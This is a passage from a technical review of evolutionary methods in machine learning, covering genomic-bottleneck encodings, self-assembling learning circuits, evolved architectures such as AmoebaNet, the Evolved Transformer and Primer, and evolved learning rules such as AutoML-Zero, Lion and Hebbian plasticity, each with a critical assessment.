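Each later training run saves 1,597 − 148 = 1,449 epochs, so it takes about 27,600 runs to save as much computation as the search used. The whole experiment ran on a laptop, so the total computation was small. But anyone who needed another network for the same task could copy a trained one, so a search like this is worthwhile only if the evolved weights also speed up learning on many other tasks.

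Selection may not even have caused the speed-up. The final network's lineage had accumulated 4,000 rounds of mutation. If selection did little to oppose them, each weight would typically have moved by

0.01 × √4,000 ≈ 0.63

The starting weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1, with a typical size of about 0.06, so mutation alone could have made the weights about ten times larger. Larger starting weights can speed up gradient descent.

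Small starting weights can slow learning. Suppose a network has two weights in a row, *a* and *b*, so its output is *a* × *b* times its input, and the product should be 1. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both change slowly while both are small. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a loss of half the squared error, the product takes about 40 steps to reach 0.9 if both weights start at 0.06, but about 13 if they start at 0.63. Midler and Vazquez used a larger network with a different unit function, so we can't tell from this example how much of their speed-up has the same cause.

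Two of their other findings fit this explanation. First, the number of epochs fell steadily over the generations, which would also happen if the weights simply kept growing. Second, ordinary networks began by separating plants from animals and then made finer distinctions, such as birds from fish, but in the most evolved networks the differences between internal responses to these categories stayed about the same throughout training. Large random weights can have this effect because they give each item a distinct internal response from the start, so learning needs to change those responses less.

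The pole-balancing task offers some evidence that selection did matter. Before further training, the evolved network could not balance the pole, but it pushed in the same direction as successful networks more often than chance. Larger random weights would not obviously have this effect. However, Midler and Vazquez describe repeating the comparison with new situations, not with newly evolved networks, so the agreement may be specific to one network.

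The main result has a similar weakness. The standard deviation in training time was 159 epochs for ordinary networks and zero for the evolved one, which suggests the repeated runs all started from the same evolved weights. If so, the very small p-value is not evidence that another evolutionary run would succeed.

None of the reported comparisons separates the effect of selection from that of accumulated mutation. The ordinary networks started with small weights, and the networks evolved without lifetime training were selected for performing the task directly. The simplest control would repeat all 4,000 generations with the same mutations but choose the parents at random. If those networks also learned in about 150 epochs, selection would not be needed to explain the speed-up. Another control would shuffle the evolved weights within each layer, as researchers have done with small artificial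 genomes. This keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement, so any advantage that disappears must have come from the arrangement.

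## Can a small artificial genome give a network useful innate structure?

The genomes that Midler and Vazquez evolved listed every starting weight. An animal's genome is far too small to do this for a large brain, so it must hold rules for building one. Engineers call such a genome an indirect encoding. Several groups have tested whether networks built from such rules can do anything useful before they learn.

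### Rules instead of lists

In 2007 the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley introduced compositional pattern-producing networks, which combine simple functions such as bell curves and sine waves. Such a network takes the coordinates of a point and returns a value, so it can draw a pattern over any area. A sine wave makes the pattern repeat, and a function that ignores the sign of a coordinate makes it symmetrical. Two years later, Stanley and colleagues introduced HyperNEAT, which uses a small network of this kind to set the connections of another neural network. The small network takes the coordinates of two neurons and returns the strength of their connection, and an evolutionary algorithm improves it.

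For example, consider the rule

strength = e^(−*d*²)

where *d* is the distance between two neurons. It connects neighbours strongly and distant neurons hardly at all, however many neurons there are. But it cannot adjust one connection without changing others. An indirect encoding therefore favours regular wiring, which is an inductive bias in itself.

In 2019, Adam Gaier and David Ha searched for weight-agnostic networks by varying which neurons were connected and leaving the weights random. If such a network performs well, its structure must be responsible.

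### The genomic bottleneck algorithm

Zador had suggested that a small genome might be an advantage. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), which Zador co-wrote, tested this with two kinds of network. The p-network (for phenotype) performs the task, and a much smaller g-network (for genome) generates the p-network's weights.

Every neuron in the p-network has a label made of binary digits. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Suppose the first digit shows whether a neuron is in the left or right half of its layer. A g-network that learned to connect neurons whose first digits match would use that one rule to set all million possible connections between two layers of 1,000 neurons.

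Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Train the p-network on the task for a short time.
2. Train the g-network to reproduce the p-network's new weights from the labels.
3. Replace the p-network's weights with the g-network's output, and return to step 1.

The g-network is too small to reproduce the weights exactly, so step 3 discards whatever the g-network cannot express. Step 1 then repairs some of the damage. After 500 rounds, the p-network has weights that both perform well and follow rules simple enough for the g-network to express.

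The first test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The p-network had 636,010 parameters and the main g-networks had 1,973 in total, which is 322-fold compression. On a more difficult collection, the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, a nine-layer convolutional network had a separate g-network for the weights of each layer. The p-networks classified these percentages of new images correctly:

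| Images | Compression | Before any training | After ordinary full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 322-fold | 94 | 98 |
| MNIST digits | 1,038-fold | 79 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 92-fold | 76 | 89 |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on either collection. Compression also worked for two video games. In BeamRider, a network with 3.3 million parameters started close to its fully trained score even after about 3,500-fold compression.

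These ratios leave out some information that the researchers supplied. In the digit experiment, each pixel's label encoded its position, and the labels of adjacent pixels differed in only one digit, which made it easy for the g-network to give neighbouring pixels similar weights. An animal's genome would also have to specify such a layout, or the chemical signals that produce it.

### Starting well is different from learning fast

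A genome can help a network by making it perform well before training or by making it learn faster. On CIFAR-10, Shuvaev and colleagues found only the first benefit. When they shifted a compressed network's learning curve along the time axis, it matched the curve of a network that started from random weights. The compressed network had in effect skipped the early part of training. If an ordinary network needed five passes through the data to reach 76 per cent accuracy and fifteen more to reach 89, the compressed network would start at 76 per cent and still need fifteen passes to reach 89.

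Midler and Vazquez's evolved networks, by contrast, only learned faster. Their experiment had no control with shuffled weights, but a version of that control exists for the digits.

When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the weights the g-network had generated for MNIST, accuracy before training fell to chance, but the network still learned much faster than usual. The initial accuracy had therefore depended on how the weights were arranged. Much of the faster learning must have come from something that shuffling preserves, such as the sizes of the weights, so faster learning alone is weak evidence that a genome contains useful structure.

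A good start matters more to an animal than to an engineer. The paper illustrates this with a simple model of survival:

chance of surviving one time step = 1 − α × (1 − *c*)

where *c* is the share of correct responses and α measures how dangerous mistakes are. If α is 0.1, a newborn that is right 94 per cent of the time has a 99.4 per cent chance of surviving each step. One that guesses among ten options has a 91 per cent chance until it learns. In the simulation, animals with high innate performance replaced the others within several dozen generations. An engineer loses nothing when an untrained network makes mistakes, so compression is more valuable to engineers if it also helps with new tasks.

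### Transfer to new tasks

The first attempt at transfer failed. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows clothing, and a network whose genome came from the digits learned it slightly more slowly than a network with random weights. The compressed network's weights had looked promising because their main patterns resembled general detectors of edges and stripes, while an ordinary network's resembled particular digits. Shuvaev and colleagues suspect that the digits were too simple to require features that would help with other images.

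Transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers worked much better. Starting from ordinary CIFAR-10 weights cut training from about 20 passes to one. Weights from the g-networks did equally well, with 92 times fewer parameters to transfer.

The benefit came from the early layers. When only the first layer came from the g-network and the others started with random weights, the network reached 50 per cent accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 when the first layer came directly from the trained network. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch, presumably because those layers were specific to the original categories. Compression can therefore speed up learning on a new task, although it did not on the original one. Shuffling the transferred weights would show how much of this gain depends on their arrangement.

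Another experiment used a simulated cheetah that earned rewards for running forwards. With ordinary training, the cheetah often moved in odd ways, such as tumbling or sliding on its back. Networks with a genome about a fifth of their size ran normally from the first episode. When the researchers raised gravity by 50 per cent, these networks also performed badly at first, but they adapted within several hundred episodes, much faster than ordinarily trained networks.

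Shuvaev and colleagues explain that the odd solutions did not work under higher gravity, so the ordinary networks had to unlearn them. This is plausible, but compression may also have helped in other ways. Ordinary training sometimes produced a conventional runner too, and testing only those networks under higher gravity would separate the effect of the gait from that of compression. The compression was also only 4.9-fold, so this result is weak evidence about genomes hundreds of times smaller than their networks.

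### Wiring by gene expression

Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, use an encoding closer to biology. Each neuron expresses several genes at different levels, and a shared table specifies how strongly each pair of genes promotes a connection. In matrix form,

*W* = *X*<sub>in</sub> *O* *X*<sub>out</sub>ᵀ

where *X*<sub>in</sub> and *X*<sub>out</sub> contain the gene levels of the sending and receiving neurons, and *O* is the shared table. Suppose a sending neuron expresses only gene 1 and a receiving neuron expresses only gene 2, both at level 1. If the table's entry for that pair is 0.5, the connection has strength 0.5, and so does every other connection between neurons with the same levels.

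The researchers first encoded a network that connects 784 pixels directly to ten digit scores. With one gene it classified nearly 25 per cent of digits correctly, and with nine it reached 93 per cent, as good as ordinary training. Nine genes are enough because the network picks the highest of the ten scores, which depends only on the nine independent differences between them. But the genome had to include the gene levels of every pixel, so it was still 90 per cent as large as the network.

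A second version places the neurons on a grid and makes each gene's expression fade with distance from a centre. Three numbers then describe a gene's expression across a layer of any size. For a network with a hidden layer of 784 neurons, this genome gave over 90 per cent accuracy with less than 0.1 per cent of the usual number of parameters.

The comparison method has no genes or grid and multiplies a fixed table of random numbers by a small table of learned ones. In the network with a hidden layer, it needed about as many parameters to reach the same accuracy. The extreme compression is therefore probably due more to how easy the digits are to classify than to the biological rules.

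The rules may help more on harder images. On CIFAR-10, the researchers used gene expression to generate separate weights for every position in a small convolutional network, instead of sharing weights between positions. This network reached 52.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 50.6 per cent for the usual design with the same number of free parameters.

In these tests the genome had to produce a finished network. Barabási and colleagues also trained genomes to produce networks that learn well. They used Omniglot, a collection of characters from many alphabets. The network trained on one example of each of five unfamiliar characters, for two steps of gradient descent, and was then tested on new examples. The outer loop was MAML, the gradient-based method that Fernando and colleagues had compared with evolution.

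| Starting weights | Best accuracy after two learning steps |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 89.5% |
| Genes, 10-fold compression | 90.5% |
| Genes, 25-fold compression | 89.3% |
| Genes on a grid, 500-fold compression | 86.1% |
| Genes on a grid, 1,000-fold compression | 83.2% |

The uncompressed network learned nearly as well, so most of the ability to learn from one example came from MAML. The bottleneck's benefit was clearer with longer training, when the uncompressed network overfitted and its accuracy fell, while the compressed networks kept their accuracy. Stopping early could avoid much of that loss, but an engineer would need separate test characters to know when to stop.

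### Growing a network from one cell

Developmental encodings grow the network step by step, whereas in the encodings so far a formula produces all the connections at once. Neural developmental programs, which Elias Najarro and colleagues introduced in 2023, grow the network through repeated local changes. *MorphoNAS* (Glybovets and Medvid, 2025) imitates the chemistry of an embryo. A single cell releases chemicals that spread across a grid and inhibit one another. When their concentrations cross thresholds set by the genome, cells divide or turn into neurons, and neurons extend connections towards higher concentrations.

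Unlike the previous two groups, Glybovets and Medvid searched for genomes with an evolutionary algorithm. In one task, the grown network had to have given numbers of neurons, connections, and neurons without incoming connections. The 20 targets had between 8 and 31 neurons, and each was reached in at least one of its 20 runs. Dense networks were the hardest. For the target with 30 neurons and 232 connections, only a quarter of runs succeeded.

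In the other task, networks of up to 100 neurons had to balance a pole on a cart, with no learning after growth. In 94 of 100 runs, the initial population of 500 random genomes already contained a perfect solution, so no evolution was needed. If each genome had the same independent chance of success, that chance was about one in 180. Glybovets and Medvid cite earlier work in which more than 3 per cent of networks with random weights could balance the pole. The two rates may not be strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that growth made useful networks more common.

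Evolution had more effect when the score penalised networks with many connections. In 72 per cent of runs, the solutions then had only six or seven neurons, and six is the minimum for four inputs and two outputs. But a genome with three chemicals contains about 50 numbers, and six neurons have only 30 possible connections to one another. A list of the connections would have been shorter than the genome, so this task cannot show the advantage of a small genome.

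### Repeating a module with small changes

Larger networks give an indirect encoding more repetition to exploit. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, built networks from copies of a module with 20 to 80 neurons. In one task, the network read a stream of binary digits and reported whether the last *n* contained an odd number of 1s. The first module handled *n* = 2. Once it was reliable, the researchers added a copy for *n* = 3, and so on up to at least 40. In the other task, the network reported whether the latest digit matched the one *n* steps earlier.

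All copies had the same internal connections, but the connections from one module to the next had to vary. The group had found in earlier work that copying those as well failed. They therefore compared training these connections directly with training a small g-network to generate them. With modules of 80 neurons, each new module adds 6,400 connections to train directly, while the g-network hardly grows.

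The g-network came close to copying the same connections across modules. Correlations between the connections in different modules were 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 after direct training. A nearly uniform pattern with small adjustments was therefore enough, and the g-network's small size pushed training towards it.

The generated networks were also more robust to random changes to these connections when modules had fewer than 60 neurons. Some of this robustness might reflect larger weights, because the changes had the same absolute size for both methods even though the weights differed in scale. The g-network did not always make training easier, as some g-networks took a long time to begin making progress, depending on their random starting values.

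### Gradients in both loops

Shuvaev and colleagues trained both the p-network and the g-network by gradient descent. They describe the process as similar to Lamarckian evolution, because what the p-network learns changes the genome. Gradient descent on the g-network finds the genetic changes that reproduce the learned weights, the step that Hinton and Nowlan considered very hard. Barabási and colleagues also trained their genomes with gradients, as did Hamidi and colleagues. The three studies therefore show what small genomes can express, but not whether mutation and selection could find such genomes.

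A small genome should at least reduce the computation an evolutionary search needs. By the earlier formula for evolution strategies, a population of 30 achieves about 1.5 per cent of a gradient step's improvement with the MNIST genome's 1,973 parameters, and about 0.005 per cent with the full network's 636,010. The formula assumes an evenly curved landscape, which a small genome may not have, since each of its parameters affects many weights at once.

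*Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (Granier, Wilmes and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues from anatomy that a few blueprints, which specify how cell types connect, can describe much of the wiring of the cerebral cortex. It also reports that such compressed descriptions are well suited to search without gradients.

### Circuits that assemble their own learning machinery

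A genome might need to specify even less if the machinery for learning could organise itself. Backpropagation needs precise wiring, because the error must travel back through connections that mirror the forward ones. *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning* (Liao, Ziyin and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in October 2026) shows how a network can develop a working alternative from random connections.

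Their network has two streams of neurons. The ascending stream turns an image into an answer, and the descending stream carries the error back from the output. Connections run within each stream and between them in both directions. All of them start at random and change by the same kind of rule:

change = learning rate × signal at the receiving neuron × signal from the sending neuron − decay

For connections within a stream, the signal at the receiving neuron comes from the other stream. The rule uses only information available at the connection, and no neuron needs to calculate a slope.

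The connections between the streams become mirror images on their own. When two neurons at the same level, one in each stream, connect to each other in both directions, both connections change by the product of the same two signals. If their learning rates are equal, the difference between the connections changes only through decay. With a decay of 1 per cent per step, a difference of 1 shrinks to 0.37 after 100 steps and to less than 0.01 after 500.

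Liao and colleagues prove that when the two streams are well aligned, the ascending connections approximately follow the gradient, multiplied by a matrix that the network also learns. Like the covariance matrix in Lande's equation, this matrix can change the direction of a step but cannot point it towards higher loss. The proof also requires the descending path to match the ascending one closely, which the rules do not guarantee. In a network with three hidden layers, the mismatch shrank on most layers. In one run with four hidden layers, it grew on some layers as training failed, although adjusting the learning rates can often prevent such failures.

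The method slightly outperformed backpropagation on six of seven image collections. On CIFAR-10, it scored 51.9 per cent against 50.4. The networks were small and fully connected, and both scores were well below the 89 per cent of the convolutional network that Shuvaev and colleagues used, so the result does not show that the method would work at a larger scale. The researchers also tried 64 combinations of learning rates and used the best.

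The experiment still assumes two separate streams, an error signal that enters at the right place, and suitable learning rates. Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio (2025), in *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines*, removed the assumption of separate streams. They started with randomly connected neurons and let an evolutionary algorithm add and remove connections, scoring each circuit by its loss after 100 steps of learning. Over 200 generations, the learning updates in four-neuron circuits became increasingly aligned with the gradient, even though the algorithm never calculated one. Circuits of 100 neurons showed a similar trend, though the task was only to fit a linear relationship.

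*How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (Michalowski, 2026) quotes Liao on the motivation: "The brain has to organize itself." A rule that applies to every synapse takes up no more of the genome when the brain is larger. The genome therefore may not need to list the connections that carry errors back through the brain. It would still have to specify the broad layout and, above all, where the error signal comes from. In these experiments the researchers supplied the correct answers, which animals rarely receive.

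Such a network also starts with no knowledge of its task. A colt born with only this machinery would have to learn to walk from scratch, so its genome must also supply some useful wiring. Shuvaev and colleagues propose extending their method to optimise the wiring and the learning rules together.

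## What have evolutionary searches over architectures and learning rules found?

An evolutionary search can look for a network's architecture, or for the rule that trains it, while gradient descent sets the weights. Other engineers can copy the resulting design, so we can check whether they still use it.

### From single neurons to whole layers

In 2002, Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced NEAT, which evolves a network's structure and weights together. The genome lists every neuron and connection. The first networks are very simple, and a mutation can change a weight, add a connection or insert a neuron into an existing connection. Two parents may have genomes of different lengths, so NEAT gives each structural mutation a number when it first appears and uses these numbers to match genes during recombination. A new neuron often reduces performance until its weights have adapted.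 NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species and makes each network compete mainly within its own species, which gives new structures time to improve.

The textbook chapter *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2006 experiment that combined NEAT with Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning. The combination outperformed both NEAT alone and Q-learning with a hand-designed network. But Q-learning did as well as the combination when it started from one of the best networks NEAT had evolved, so the evolved network accounted for much of the advantage. NEAT lists every connection in a network, which becomes impractical for large networks, and researchers now use it mainly for small problems and as a baseline.

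*Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (Real, Moore and colleagues, 2017) made whole layers the unit of mutation. Each genome described a graph of layers and a learning rate, and the first networks had one layer and no convolutions. Mutations could insert, remove or resize a convolution, or add a connection that skipped layers. The algorithm repeatedly picked two of 1,000 networks at random, deleted the less accurate one, and trained a mutated copy of the other by gradient descent. Children kept their parent's trained weights wherever the layers still fitted, which is a form of Lamarckian inheritance.

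The best network from five runs classified 94.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while the best hand-designed network at the time reached 96.7. Each run took about 9 × 10^19 arithmetic operations. Without inherited weights, accuracy fell to 92.2 per cent. When the search chose at random which networks to keep, accuracy fell to 87.3 per cent in the same time on the same hardware. However, the random search performed only about 1/450 as many operations, because it kept producing tiny networks, so the gap does not measure how much selection would help with equal computation.

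*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) narrowed the search. Every network was a stack of repeated modules called cells, and the genome described only the inside of two kinds of cell. Each cell had five steps. A step took two earlier results, applied one of eight operations (such as a convolution) to each, and added the outcomes. A mutation changed one operation or one input.

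In each round the algorithm picked 25 of 100 networks, trained a mutated copy of the best of them, and discarded the oldest network in the population instead of the worst. Discarding by age limits the effect of lucky accuracy measurements. If 100 equally good networks varied in measured accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the luckiest would typically look 0.75 points better than average. If the algorithm discarded the worst network each round, the lucky one could keep producing offspring indefinitely. Because every network is eventually discarded, a design lasts only if its descendants also train well.

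The search trained 20,000 small networks on 450 graphics processors for about seven days. The best design, AmoebaNet-A, reached a record 83.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, when enlarged to 469 million parameters. A version with about 87 million parameters scored 82.8 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for a network that reinforcement learning had found among the same possible cells. In five matched runs of each method, evolution improved faster at first, but reinforcement learning caught up, and both did better than random search.

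Image classification has since moved to vision transformers and newer convolutional networks, so AmoebaNet is mostly of historical interest. However, later searches adopted its rule of discarding the oldest candidate.

### Evolving the transformer

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the standard design for language models. For each token, it calculates three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. Attention compares the token's query with the keys of other tokens to calculate how much weight to give each token's value. A feed-forward block then processes each token separately.

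*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes a search for a better transformer among about 10^115 possible designs. The search scored candidates by how well they learned to translate English into German. Training one transformer fully took ten hours on a TPU, Google's processor for machine learning, so candidates had to pass hurdles. Each one trained briefly, and only those that scored above the population's average trained for longer. More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates failed at the first hurdle. The search took 979 million training steps, or about 33,000 TPU-hours at the ordinary transformer's speed. Without hurdles, it would have taken 3.6 billion steps.

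The winning design added wide convolutions to the lower part of each block and left the upper part almost unchanged. With 131 million parameters, it slightly outperformed an ordinary transformer with 210 million. But its advantage shrank as networks grew. On BLEU, a standard translation score, it led by 0.7 points at 7 million parameters and by 0.2 points at about 220 million.

Google used the Evolved Transformer in Meena, a chatbot from 2020. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) estimates that this reuse saved about 15 times as much energy as the search had used. It also found that a widely quoted estimate of the search's energy use was nearly a hundred times too high. A search can therefore save more energy than it uses if large models adopt the result, but the Evolved Transformer did not become a standard design.

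*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) describes a search over smaller components. Each genome was a program made of basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Attention was not one of these operations, but a program could build it from them. The search scored each program by how well its model predicted text after a fixed amount of computation, so a change that slowed each training step could still improve the score if the model then needed far fewer steps. The search tested about 25,000 programs. Early stopping reduced the average computation per program from 24 TPU-hours to about 1.1, for a total of roughly 27,500 TPU-hours.

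Two changes brought most of the improvement:

- **Squared ReLU.** The feed-forward block of the original transformer uses ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Primer then squares the result, so 3 becomes 9 and −2 becomes 0.
- **Short convolutions.** Primer combines each number in a token's query, key and value with the corresponding numbers from the two tokens before it.

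The evolved program also contained parts that made no difference, such as a multiplication by −1.12, and its sharing of weights between queries and keys generally hurt performance. As Gould and Lewontin warned about the traits of organisms, a feature's presence in a successful design is not evidence that the feature helps. By testing the changes separately, So and colleagues could check whether each one helped.

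The size of the improvement depends heavily on which model is used for comparison. The table gives the TPU-hours that three models, each with about 537 million parameters, needed to reach the same perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. T5 is a Google transformer from 2019, and the improved version adds components that people had designed since then.

| Perplexity reached | Original T5 | Improved T5 | Primer |
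|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15,700 | 4,600 | 3,800 |
| 12.69 | Not reached | 16,500 | 8,300 |

Primer needed about a quarter of the computation of the original T5, and *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports this as a 4.2-fold speed-up. Human designers had already achieved most of that gain. Primer was only about 1.2 times as efficient as the improved T5 at the first level of quality, though it was twice as efficient at the second. So and colleagues acknowledge that training the older model for longer than necessary can inflate such ratios, which is why they copied T5's published training set-up exactly.

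### How much does the search space contribute?

People choose the search space, which is the set of designs a search can reach, and their choice can account for much of the result. The space that produced AmoebaNet has about 10^29 ways to fill in the two cells, counting duplicates. But every resulting network is a deep stack of standard image operations with connections that skip cells, so even a randomly chosen one benefits from years of human design.

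For random search, the proportion of good designs matters more than the size of the space. If 1 per cent of designs are good enough, 200 random tries have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one. If only one in a million is good enough, the chance is 0.02 per cent. *Hierarchical Representations for Efficient Architecture Search* (2017) reports that, in a different space of image networks, the best of 200 random architectures was very competitive and took only an hour to find. Evolution found the best network in that study, but much of its success must have come from the search space.

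Many early studies did not make this comparison carefully. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) found that none of the published methods it surveyed was exactly reproducible, and that most papers reported only the best architecture, apparently from a single search. Li and Talwalkar's random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method of the time. The same year, Kaicheng Yu and colleagues found that the leading search methods performed, on average, about as well as choosing architectures at random.

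Selection may still be useful despite these results, since random search performs badly in a more open space. In Primer's space, 78 per cent of random programs of the same length as the transformer's became numerically unstable within five minutes of training. But evolution also fails there if it starts from random programs, which is why So and colleagues filled the first population with copies of the transformer.

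The Evolved Transformer experiments measured the effect of starting a search from a human design. Searches that began with the transformer reached an average perplexity of 4.50 on the translation task, better than the transformer's 4.75. Searches that began with random designs reached only 5.23, worse than the transformer. In an open search space, human knowledge enters through the first population rather than through the available parts, as it does in a narrow space.

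### Do the improvements carry over?

A design's success in one laboratory may depend on details of that laboratory's software. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt many proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase and tested them on the same tasks. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that helped were minor, made the model larger or slower, or had originally been developed in that codebase.

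Narang and colleagues tested the Evolved Transformer among a group of new architectures that, with a few exceptions, performed poorly. The test may have been slightly unfair to it, because they kept all training settings fixed, while the Evolved Transformer's designers had found that it worked best with a different learning-rate schedule. But engineers have less reason to adopt a new design if they have to retune the training settings before it helps.

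Squared ReLU has done better. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of 19 newer changes in language models with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 23 billion tokens. With squared ReLU, the average score on 12 sets of questions rose from 48.3 to 48.8 per cent. The gain was 2.4 times the typical variation between repeated runs of the unchanged model, which would look significant in a single test. But 19 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold produce about one false alarm on average, and the gain was no longer significant after correction for this.

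Only two changes, both designed by people, passed the corrected test, and one of them made training fail at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The result for squared ReLU is still respectable. The unchanged model already used SwiGLU, a newer hand-designed function, so squared ReLU seems at least as good as the standard choice in this test, and it is simpler.

Engineers still use squared ReLU in the feed-forward blocks of language models such as RWKV-7, which Sarkar and colleagues trained with EGGROLL, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4. Some newer alternatives to attention, such as Gated DeltaNet, apply short convolutions to queries, keys and values, although the idea may not have come from Primer. Engineers thus kept the small pieces they could add with a line or two of code and dropped the complete evolved designs. In more recent searches, a language model often writes the variants.

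### Starting from networks that nature evolved

*TRON* (Zacharopoulos, Bekou and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that takes its starting networks from maps of which proteins in a cell interact. These maps tend to be modular, and the researchers suggest that modular networks may survive mutation better than randomly wired ones.

TRON assigns a protein to each artificial neuron and connects two neurons in neighbouring layers if their proteins interact in nature. Evolution then adjusts the weights by random mutation, without gradients. If a population stops improving, further mutations swap some neurons' proteins for others and rewire the network to match. TRON keeps the altered networks in a separate "quarantine" population for a while to shield them from competition, as NEAT does with its species.

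Zacharopoulos and colleagues compared TRON with NEAT and four other gradient-free methods, including CMA-ES. The first three tasks in the table involved sorting scientific papers by topic, and the others involved predicting a number, such as a house price. All scores are averages over repeated runs, and higher is better.

| Task | TRON | Best rival | NEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.826 | 0.743 | 0.519 |
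| CiteSeer | 0.725 | 0.707 | 0.622 |
| PubMed | 0.831 | 0.773 | 0.751 |
| Diabetes | 0.561 | 0.412 | 0.405 |
| Friedman | 0.896 | 0.824 | 0.734 |
| California | 0.734 | 0.729 | 0.549 |

TRON had the highest average on every task, but the experiment does not show that the proteins were responsible because, as the researchers acknowledge, they have not separated the effect of the protein maps from the effects of species and quarantine. They also change the natural pattern before using it, removing proteins with few interactions and favouring those with many links to the next layer. A protein with four such links is about eight times as likely to be chosen as one with two.

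A better control would shuffle the interactions while keeping each protein's number of links, and leave the rest of TRON unchanged. If the shuffled maps did equally well, the benefit would come from sparse wiring or the search method, not from how natural selection had arranged the interactions.

On Diabetes, TRON scored between 0.559 and 0.568 in every run, while CMA-ES ranged from −0.26 to 0.79. Each of the five rival methods had at least one run well above TRON's best. The researchers regard TRON's narrow range as a sign of stability, but such a large difference in spread could also arise if the methods were not all given the same training and test split of a small data set. The comparison included no network trained by gradient descent, so it doesn't show whether TRON is competitive with ordinary training.

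### Rediscovering gradient descent

All of these searches used a predetermined method for setting the weights. In 2020, Esteban Real, Chen Liang, David So and Quoc Le tried to evolve the learning algorithm too, in AutoML-Zero. Each genome was a program with three parts. The first set up the memory, the second made a prediction, and the third could change the memory after receiving the correct answer. The programs could use basic mathematical operations on numbers, lists and tables, but had no operation for calculating a derivative. The search started with empty programs and scored each program by its accuracy on small tasks after learning.

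On simple tasks, evolution arrived at a linear model with the update

new weight = old weight + learning rate × error × input

which is gradient descent on the squared error. Suppose the weight is 1, the input is 2 and the correct answer is 5. The prediction is 2, so the error is 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.6 and the next prediction is 3.2, which is closer to 5. The program follows the slope without any instruction to calculate one, because a subtraction and two multiplications happen to produce it.

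On harder tasks, evolution found a two-layer network and a working form of backpropagation. In longer searches on small images, it also rediscovered techniques such as averaging the weights over time. Evolution's advantage over random search grew with task difficulty, as expected when good programs are rare. AutoML-Zero was only demonstrated on what So and colleagues call "miniature tasks", and it did not produce an algorithm that people adopted.

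A more practical search followed in 2023, when Xiangning Chen and colleagues evolved optimisers for ordinary neural networks. They started from AdamW, a common version of Adam, and scored each program by how well it trained small models. Later stages tested promising programs on larger ones. The search cost about 3,000 TPU-days. After the researchers had removed redundant code by hand, the winner was an optimiser that they named Lion:

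*c* = 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*

new weight = old weight − η × (sign(*c*) + λ × old weight)

new *m* = 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

Here *g* is the current gradient, *m* is a running average of past gradients and λ sets the strength of a slight pull on the weights towards zero. The function sign(*c*) is +1 or −1, so every weight moves by the same amount, η, apart from that pull. For example, if *m* is 0.5 and *g* is −1, then *c* is 0.35 and the weight falls by η, although the current gradient alone would have raised it. Lion uses less memory than Adam because it stores one running average per weight instead of two.

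Chen and colleagues reported that Lion cut the computation needed to pretrain some image models by up to a factor of five, and that Google used it in a system for search advertising. The gains for language models look smaller. In 2025 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues carefully tuned about ten optimisers, including Lion, and found that the speedup of newer methods over AdamW shrank to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. The fastest optimisers, such as Muon, multiply gradients by matrices, which Lion does not. Some engineers use Lion, but it has not replaced AdamW.

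### Evolving rules for synapses

Animals have no separate training phase, and their synapses keep changing as they act. Several groups have evolved rules for such changes. *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning* describes a 1996 experiment in which Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada evolved rules for a small wheeled robot whose network had 27 connections. For each connection, the genome specified one of four versions of Hebb's rule and one of four learning rates, but not the weight, which started at a small random value. The best robots needed fewer than ten cycles of sensing and acting to learn to move through a maze without getting stuck. Their weights kept changing afterwards, although their behaviour was stable.

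Elias Najarro and Sebastian Risi evolved a more flexible rule in 2020:

change in weight = η × (*A* × sender × receiver + *B* × sender + *C* × receiver + *D*)

where "sender" and "receiver" are the activities of the two neurons. For instance, let η be 0.1, *A* be 1, *B* be −0.2, and *C* and *D* be zero. If the sender's activity is 1 and the receiver's is 0.5, the connection grows by 0.03. If the receiver is silent, the connection weakens by 0.02.

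Every connection had its own five numbers, so a network with 12,288 connections had a genome of 61,440 numbers. An evolution strategy adjusted them to make a simulated four-legged robot walk as far as possible, either undamaged or with a damaged right front leg. The weights were random at the start of each life. The evolved rules produced a working controller within 30 to 80 time steps, without any reward signal during the robot's life. They also worked with a damaged left front leg, which had not occurred during evolution. A network with evolved but fixed weights often walked well with the two bodies used during evolution but failed with the new one.

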